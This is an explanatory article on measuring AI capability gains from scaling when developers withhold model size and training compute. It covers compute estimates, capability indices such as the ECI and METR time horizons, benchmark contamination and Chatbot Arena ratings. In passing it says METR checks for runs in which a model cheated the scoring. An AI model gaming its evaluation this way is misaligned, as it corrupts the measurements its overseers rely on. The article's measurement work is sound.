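# Measuring capability gains from scaling when model size and training compute are not disclosed

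## What developers withhold, and what a gain from scaling is

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models have become far more capable since 2020. Part of the gain comes from better methods and part from scaling, which means using more computation for training through a larger model, more data or longer training. Most developers of the strongest models no longer publish the figures outsiders would need to work out how much each contributed. Outside researchers can still test the models, and they estimate the missing figures from indirect evidence such as hardware, spending, prices and response speed.

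### Parameters, training and inference

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, step by step, to improve the model's predictions. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A simple rule then gives the training compute to a good approximation:

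training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens are counted again on each pass.

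Training a dense model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple that figure. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters, those in use for a given token, enter the calculation. If the 1 billion parameters in the example were the active part of a model with 10 billion in total, the training compute would still be 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and using the total would overstate it tenfold.

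The rule describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure this stage by the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error on text held out of the training data, so lower is better. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers to make them more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and that the pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

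A model also uses compute to produce each answer. This inference compute is roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so the 1-billion-parameter model above uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses fifty times as much and may well do better on a hard problem, with the same parameters and training.

### Why size and compute became the yardstick

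A scaling law is an equation, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a model's loss to its parameters, its data or its training compute. A common form is

L(C) = E + k / C^α

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11 percent of the loss that remains above E. The improvement is steady and increasingly expensive. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, puts the same pattern in terms of capability, which improves roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

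OpenAI researchers published laws of this kind for language models in 2020. A developer could fit the curve to small, cheap runs and forecast the result of a large one before paying for it. Jared Kaplan, the first author of that work and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for this kind of forecasting. Size and compute also gave everyone else a convenient way to compare models, because each is a single number. As long as developers trained their models in much the same way, people could expect the larger model to be better.

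Epoch AI notes that compute can predict benchmark scores within one family of models, but less accurately across models that differ in data or training, though a correlation remains. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer changes the amount of compute but not the training recipe. A gain from scaling is therefore the improvement that the extra compute would have produced with methods unchanged, which is only part of the difference between a large new model and a small old one.

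### Disclosure from GPT-3 to the present

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the length of its training, about 300 billion tokens. Anyone could use the rule to estimate the training compute from these two figures, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and any account of how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the value of disclosure. The public still has only an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI bases on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

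Most other closed developers now do the same. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute of the final training run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size. Anthropic scored one of four points in that category and none for compute. AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the previous year's index but none for this one. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the two averages are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. They also observed that the most secretive developers have the models with the highest estimated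 compute.

The gap has since grown at the frontier. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) describes a timeline of leading models, none of which has a compute figure from its own developer. Almost all of the models from the past year lack even a crude outside estimate.

The size of an open-weight model, by contrast, is public because anyone can download its parameters and count them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 such releases, some of which also came with training code and data. Only two fully met the audit's standard for reporting training compute, but 37 gave the amount of training data, which an outsider can use with the model's size to apply the rule. Comparing each release with the one before it, Islam and Zaman found that disclosure of pretraining information fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in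 seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over successive releases.

Companies still give competition and safety as their reasons. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google justify some of their omissions by citing security, and they suspect that companies with very large investments in computing see the details as a competitive advantage. Nikolić suggests that companies also have a commercial motive to withhold a model's size, because size largely determines what the model costs to run and publishing it would let outsiders check a seller's costs. The competitive argument is plausible, and IBM's example does little to refute it. IBM put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company with a model of that size has less to lose by disclosing details than one at the frontier.

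Developers resumed disclosing some information in late 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and Anthropic replied with its own loss record. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure also covers post-training. The figure is only an upper bound for most of the models, and one reply to the post pointed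 out that the largest Claude models could still exceed it.

### Three questions that get run together

People often argue about three questions at once: whether capability is rising, how fast the inputs are rising, and how much of the rise in capability the inputs explain. For instance, the claim that "scaling has hit a wall" could mean that new models no longer score better, that companies have stopped adding compute, or that each addition of compute now improves scores less. Any one of these could be true while the other two were false.

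To find out whether capability is rising, a researcher needs access to the models and a set of tests that suits both old and new ones, but does not need to know how large the models are. A researcher could in principle track the inputs, which are chips, money and data, without testing any model. Explaining why capability rose requires both kinds of evidence and a way to tell what the added compute would have achieved if methods had not changed.

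Whether compute or "know-how" explains past progress matters most for forecasts. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) contrasts the two. Compute depends on a few chip factories, on power plants and on grid connections that take years to build, and governments can restrict access to advanced chips. If compute has driven most of the progress, these limits could slow future gains. Know-how has no such bottlenecks, so progress that rested on it could continue very quickly. The article draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when output could grow because people worked longer hours or because they had better machines, and only the hours had an obvious limit.

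The contrast is slightly overstated, because finding better methods takes experiments that use compute. IBM reported spending $2 million on searches for good training settings for Granite 3 8B, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run. A chip shortage would presumably slow the growth of know-how too, though nobody outside the large developers can say by how much.

### One score gap, several causes

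A simple equation shows why the explanation is so hard to get from test scores. Let S be a model's score on a capability index, a single number estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and write

S = a + b × log₁₀(C × A) + P + I

C is training compute, counting only pretraining. A is algorithmic progress. If better methods or data let a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, A is 3. The product C × A is the effective compute. P is the number of points that post-training adds, and I is the number that inference compute adds. The constants are a and b, where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Adding the terms is a simplification, because post-training may do more for a model that is already strong. Post-training also uses compute, so one could divide P further into gains from more post-training and gains from better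 post-training.

Alder and Birch are invented models from the same company. Alder scores 100, and Birch, released two years later, scores 120. Let b be 10. Each row of the table gives a possible history of Birch, with changes measured against Alder and the resulting points in brackets.

| Possible history | Training compute | Algorithmic progress | Post-training | Inference compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
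| Scale alone | ×100 (+20) | ×1 (0) | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| A mixture | ×10 (+10) | ×3.2 (+5) | +3 | +2 | +20 |
| No added training compute | ×1 (0) | ×10 (+10) | +6 | +4 | +20 |
| Less training compute | ×0.1 (−10) | ×100 (+20) | +6 | +4 | +20 |

Scaling produced the entire gain in the top row and none of it in the third. In the bottom row, the company cut its training compute by 90% and still released a better model. An outsider who has only the two scores cannot tell which row describes what happened. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several sets of causes would produce exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind does not help. Running Birch through a hundred more benchmarks would measure the 20-point gap more precisely but would not show what caused it.

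If the company disclosed that Birch took ten times as much training compute as Alder, the mixture would be the only explanation in the table that still fit, though the remaining ten points could also be split in other ways. An outside estimate rules out less. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of a factor of 31 in either direction for its least certain estimates, which it labels speculative. That factor is about one and a half powers of ten, or 15 points in this example, so uncertainty about one model's compute could account for three-quarters of the gap between the two models.

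Another difficulty is that the constant b isn't known in advance. Suppose, leaving aside post-training and inference, that a company's training compute grows fourfold every year, that it publishes the figures, and that its scores rise by 10.8 points a year. If b is 10, scaling accounts for 6 of those points and methods became three times as efficient each year. If b is 8, scaling accounts for 4.8 points and methods became 5.6 times as efficient. Both values fit every score exactly. Even with full disclosure of compute, the trend at the frontier can't distinguish them, because compute and methods improve together. A set of models built at the same time by the same methods with different amounts of compute can, because their scores differ only through the effect of compute, which b measures. Open-weight developers sometimes release such families.

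Inference compute is easier to isolate from outside, at least where the developer lets users limit how long a model reasons. The tester can then give Birch the same reasoning budget as Alder and measure how much of the gap remains. Post-training is harder to isolate because a closed developer normally sells only the finished model, so outsiders have no earlier version to test.

According to Anthropic figures reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Better pretraining can explain very little of that ten-point gain. Most of it probably came from reinforcement learning, although some may have come from differences in settings between Anthropic's evaluations. Someone who saw only the scores and assumed that each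 new Sonnet was bigger than the last would have attributed the gain to scale.

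## Putting models of different years on one capability scale

The ten-point gap between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's internal index is meaningful only because the index puts both models on one scale. Testers can often compare models released a few months apart using a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. This doesn't work for models released over several years, because few benchmarks suit both the oldest and the newest.

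### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can only separate models that get some of it right and some of it wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where the benchmark is too hard and one where it is too easy. OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

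A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. The usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100 percent, because random guessing averages 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that four more had too little information available to be rated.

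Contamination can also distort the comparison. Developers train models on web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a new model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised those answers. It scores 100 percent on that fifth and 60 percent on the rest, or 68 percent overall. An older model trained before the benchmark was written could not have memorised any answers, so eight points of the newer model's lead come from memorisation. Because the error usually favours the newer model, it tends to exaggerate progress across years.

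Testers protect themselves by keeping questions private. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also has private tasks, and it tests open-weight models on them only through hosting services that retain no data.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

A capability index gets around the narrow range of each benchmark by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that took both. Examination boards do something similar when they compare pupils who sat different papers. The version by Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, describes each model with one number and each benchmark with two:

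expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise around that point. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model three units above should score 95 percent. With a slope of 3, a model only one unit above should score 95 percent. A benchmark has a steep slope when its questions are all about equally hard, and it saturates soon after models begin to do well on it.

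Three more invented models show how the linking works. Cedar is the oldest and Fir the newest, and only Elm took both benchmarks.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 50% | not tested |
| Elm | 88% | 27% |
| Fir | not tested | 73% |

Rearranging the formula relates a score s to capability: α × (C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The scale needs a zero and a unit, so let the old benchmark have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Cedar's score of 50 percent then gives it a capability of 0, and Elm's 88 percent gives it ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. On the new benchmark, Elm scored 27 percent, which corresponds to −1. If that benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is one unit above Elm's capability, or 3. Fir's 73 percent on the new benchmark corresponds to +1, which gives it a capability of 4. Fir is therefore four units more capable than Cedar, although the two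 were never scored on the same benchmark.

The estimated gain from Elm to Fir depends heavily on the slope assumed for the new benchmark. If the slope is 2, the difficulty becomes 2.5 and Fir's capability becomes 3. The step from Elm to Fir is then half as large, and all four scores still fit perfectly. Four scores are too few to determine the five unknowns (three capabilities, one difficulty and one slope). Testing Cedar on the new benchmark would add a fifth score, which should be about 5 percent if the slope is 1 and less than 1 percent if the slope is 2. But on a test of 100 questions, that is the difference between five correct answers and one at most, and chance could easily hide it. Several models that score in the middle range on both benchmarks would link the two much more reliably.

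Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. To set the scale, they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 2.65.

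The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so the index does not assume a link between compute and capability. This let Ho and colleagues use it to estimate algorithmic progress. An index that assumed such a link would be of little use for finding out how much compute contributed.

They also describe two weaknesses. Most models do badly on the newest benchmarks, so their scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve, which probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are. A single number also can't show that models have different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. Such a mismatch can mean that a developer concentrated on one kind of task, but contamination would produce the same pattern,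 so a mismatch is a good reason to examine the benchmark more closely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores come in. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scores are rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, gets 150. The highest-scoring model at the start of 2025 was o1, with 142.7. The table lists the models that have set a record since then, using Epoch AI's data up to June 2026 and, for the last two models, its newsletter.

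| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (defines the scale) |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
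| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 169 | not in the newsletter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not in the newsletter |

The rise of 31 points since o1 is far larger than the error in any of these scores. Gains from one model to the next are less certain. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, while the interval for each score is about six points wide.

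The intervals have also grown, from 3.2 points for o3 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. One likely cause is that too few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models. Anthropic had this problem with its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most of the benchmarks were below that model's level, which made its score less certain. Few scores link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

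In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI switched to calculating the index with a Bayesian model. This method starts with a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the observed scores. To find the probability that one AI model is better than another, Epoch AI can add up the weight of all the combinations in which the first has the higher capability. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

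The scores themselves barely changed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the average shift at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. They also report two of the new comparisons, in which GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October, about three points behind Astra. If the errors in the two scores were independent, and each as large as Claude Fable 5's, a three-point lead would imply a probability of about 86 percent that Astra is ahead. The higher figure suggests that the two scores share much of their error. When a benchmark is harder than Epoch AI had estimated, the scores of all the models that did well on it rise together, and the gaps between them hardly change. Readers who compare two overlapping intervals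 by eye will therefore often underestimate how well the index separates two models.

Perfect scores are still a problem because the S-shaped curve only reaches 100 percent at infinite capability. Whoever fits the curve may have to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99 percent puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the revised index, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice will affect more of the data as more benchmarks saturate.

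### METR's time horizon

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task, checks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and fits a curve:

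probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but METR measures difficulty by human time, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be 24 minutes.

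The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than the human did. The human times also come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

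*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

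### Why the strongest models are harder to measure

METR's tasks have become too easy for the newest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those are more often guesses. Since May, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

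Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive, because timing three experts on a month-long task would mean paying for three months of skilled work to get a single data point. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), has a full title that includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

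Open-ended work is hard to score. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but judging a research plan takes an expert, and experts disagree. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of progress on this kind of work.

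The update includes a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons. An index can generally place even a task that has no human completion time because no person has ever finished it, since the task's difficulty can be estimated from which models succeed and which fail. However, a score in index points is much less informative to a reader than a number of hours.

Ho and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by translating capability into hours. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both a capability estimate and a METR time horizon, and kept the rest as a check. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62 percent. Their formula is

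time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 at its high setting, with a capability of 2.65, this gives about 180 minutes. METR's measurement was 137, which is reasonably close.

The same kind of translation is much less reliable for later models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 percent horizons derived from ECI scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. The derived figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks dramatically overstate what models can do. Part of the difference may come from applying the formula to models beyond those it was fitted to, but there is independent evidence that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Epoch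 AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nothing guarantees one unit of AI capability is the same increase anywhere on the scale, as one degree is on a thermometer. Lewis argues that without equal units, people have no basis for calling one model a big leap and another a small increment, or for describing progress as exponential.

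The size of a unit of capability depends on the curve chosen to convert capability into scores. The invented models Cedar, Elm and Fir had capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, which looks like two equal steps. If we replace each capability C with e^C and adjust the formula to match, the capabilities become 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the second step is about seven times the first. Every predicted score stays exactly the same, so no benchmark result could show which version is right. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because it was simple and resembled the way scores rise with compute and over time.

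Time horizons have a natural unit, but equal steps on their scale don't represent equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model could thus go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a small improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, would take a much larger one.

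An index still has some uses despite these problems. Stretching the scale does not change the order of the models or the probability that one is better than another. Users can also convert an ECI value into an expected result on each benchmark, using curves that Epoch AI publishes. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing a gap between models with one that people know from experience. They estimate that the gap from GPT-4 to o1-mini at its high setting is about half the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

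How much scaling contributed can be expressed in compute, so the answer need not depend on how many points the index assigns. Suppose a company trains three models with the same old methods. The one with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 100, the one with 10²⁵ scores 110 and the one with 10²⁶ scores 120. A new model made with better methods and 10²⁵ FLOP also scores 120. The better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. This would still be true if the index gave the new model and the 10²⁶ FLOP model 500 points each, because the comparison only requires that they tie.

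The reply is weaker at the frontier, where there is usually no old-method model as capable as the new one, because nobody would use that much compute on outdated methods. The researcher then has to extend the old trend beyond the data, so the shape of the scale matters again. Lewis's objection is therefore strongest for the newest models and for any claim that progress has sped up.

### Inference compute and test setup

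A score also depends on how the tester ran the model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A rival that scored 80 percent on the standard setup would appear about ten points ahead of Astra or twenty points behind, depending on which Astra score was used.

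The effect on an index could be large. With a slope of 1, a score of 70.3 percent puts a model 0.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a perfect score entered as 99 percent puts it 4.6 units above. Scores on other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the estimate for a model with few scores would still change noticeably.

Both results are valid, but the standard setup measures how a model performs under the same conditions as other models, while the adapted one measures what it can do with suitable tools. METR leans toward the adapted approach. It chooses a scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps) for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. Much of the data behind the ECI comes from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, and Epoch AI lists better like-for-like testing among the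 improvements it wants.

Inference compute raises a similar problem, because part of the newer models' lead could come from using more compute on each answer. If that explained most of the recent gains, progress would depend on how much users were willing to pay.

The ECI data allow a rough check of how much extra compute per answer raises scores. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which use more compute per answer. The Pro version scored 0.5 points more than the standard one for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the standard models rose by 11.6 points, from o3 to GPT-5.5. A change from standard to Pro would account for at most about a quarter of that rise. Models that don't reason at length also improved, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 two years later.

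Reasoning itself made a bigger difference. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its open-weight model Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Both have the same number of parameters, but the direct version scored 139.0 and the reasoning version scored 144.8. The gap of nearly six points comes from both the longer answers and the training that taught the model to use them.

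Higher inference compute probably explains a good part of the jump when reasoning models arrived and a smaller part of the gains since. The check is incomplete because GPT-5.5's standard version may use more compute per answer than o3 did. The ECI can't settle this because, according to Aigazine, an AI news outlet, Epoch AI now takes each model's best result across all settings, which favours models whose top setting uses a lot of compute.

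A tester could measure how much of a score gap comes from longer answers by running both models at several token budgets. Suppose Cedar scores 40 percent with 1,000 tokens per answer, 50 percent with 10,000 and 60 percent with 100,000, while Elm scores 50, 60 and 70 percent at the same budgets. If each model runs at its usual setting, 1,000 tokens for Cedar and 100,000 for Elm, the gap is 30 points. The gap is only 10 points when both use the same budget, so two-thirds of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

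Even then, models given the same number of tokens can use different amounts of compute, because a model with five times as many active parameters uses five times as much compute for an answer of the same length. Outside testers can set the same token or dollar limit for each model, but they can't be sure the compute limit is the same without knowing the models' sizes.

### Rules for a fair comparison

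A researcher who wants to compare models from different years can avoid most of these errors with a few precautions.

1. Test the old and new models again with the same version of the benchmark, the same tools and the same scoring. Do this while the old models are still available. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

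2. Link old and new benchmarks through several models that score between roughly 20 and 80 percent on both. A single model in common can't fix the slope, and scores near 0 or 100 percent say little about capability.

3. Use private questions where possible, or questions written after the developers had finished training all the models. If a model does far better on the public questions than on similar private ones, leave the public score out.

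4. Run each model at several inference budgets and report the tokens and the cost per answer. Publish the result on a common setup next to the best result with a custom one, and never compare one model's custom result with another's standard result.

5. Take all the index values from the same release of the same index. An ECI score from October 2026 and one from late November come from different calculations, and a difference of a point or so between them may have nothing to do with the models.

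6. Give the uncertainty of the gap between two models, since the separate intervals can mislead. Then repeat the calculation with each benchmark left out in turn. If the gap shrinks sharply when one benchmark goes, the result is mostly about that benchmark.

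## What users' reports can and cannot show

Benchmarks leave out most of what people do with a model, so researchers often check an index score against users' experience. These reports include votes on anonymous answers, reviews written at a model's release, complaints that a model has got worse, and tests on real work. Users can notice faults that benchmarks miss, such as a correct but unreadable answer. But they judge a finished product, and its performance depends on much besides the model.

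### How votes become a rating

The best-known collection of users' judgments is Chatbot Arena, a website started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. The software developer Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a visitor submits a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and picks the better response. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from swaying the vote.

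Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The formula uses the same S-shaped curve that underlies the ECI, with a rival model in place of the benchmark. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 200 means winning 76 percent. If model A beats B 64 percent of the time, and B beats C 64 percent of the time, the formula puts A 200 points above C even if nobody has compared A with C.

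The rating measures which answers visitors prefer, and they would sometimes choose differently if they could check the answers. Someone who asks for a proof may not be able to tell a valid proof from one that only looks valid, and may vote for the one with the clearer layout.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

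The best of many scores tends to be too high, even when the versions tested are identical. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each rating will have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest rating will be, on average, about 22 points too high. New votes after release should gradually correct the error.

Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger effect of about 100 points from testing ten versions. Random error in the votes is too small to produce that, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the versions. Picking the best version is harmless if the company then releases it. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

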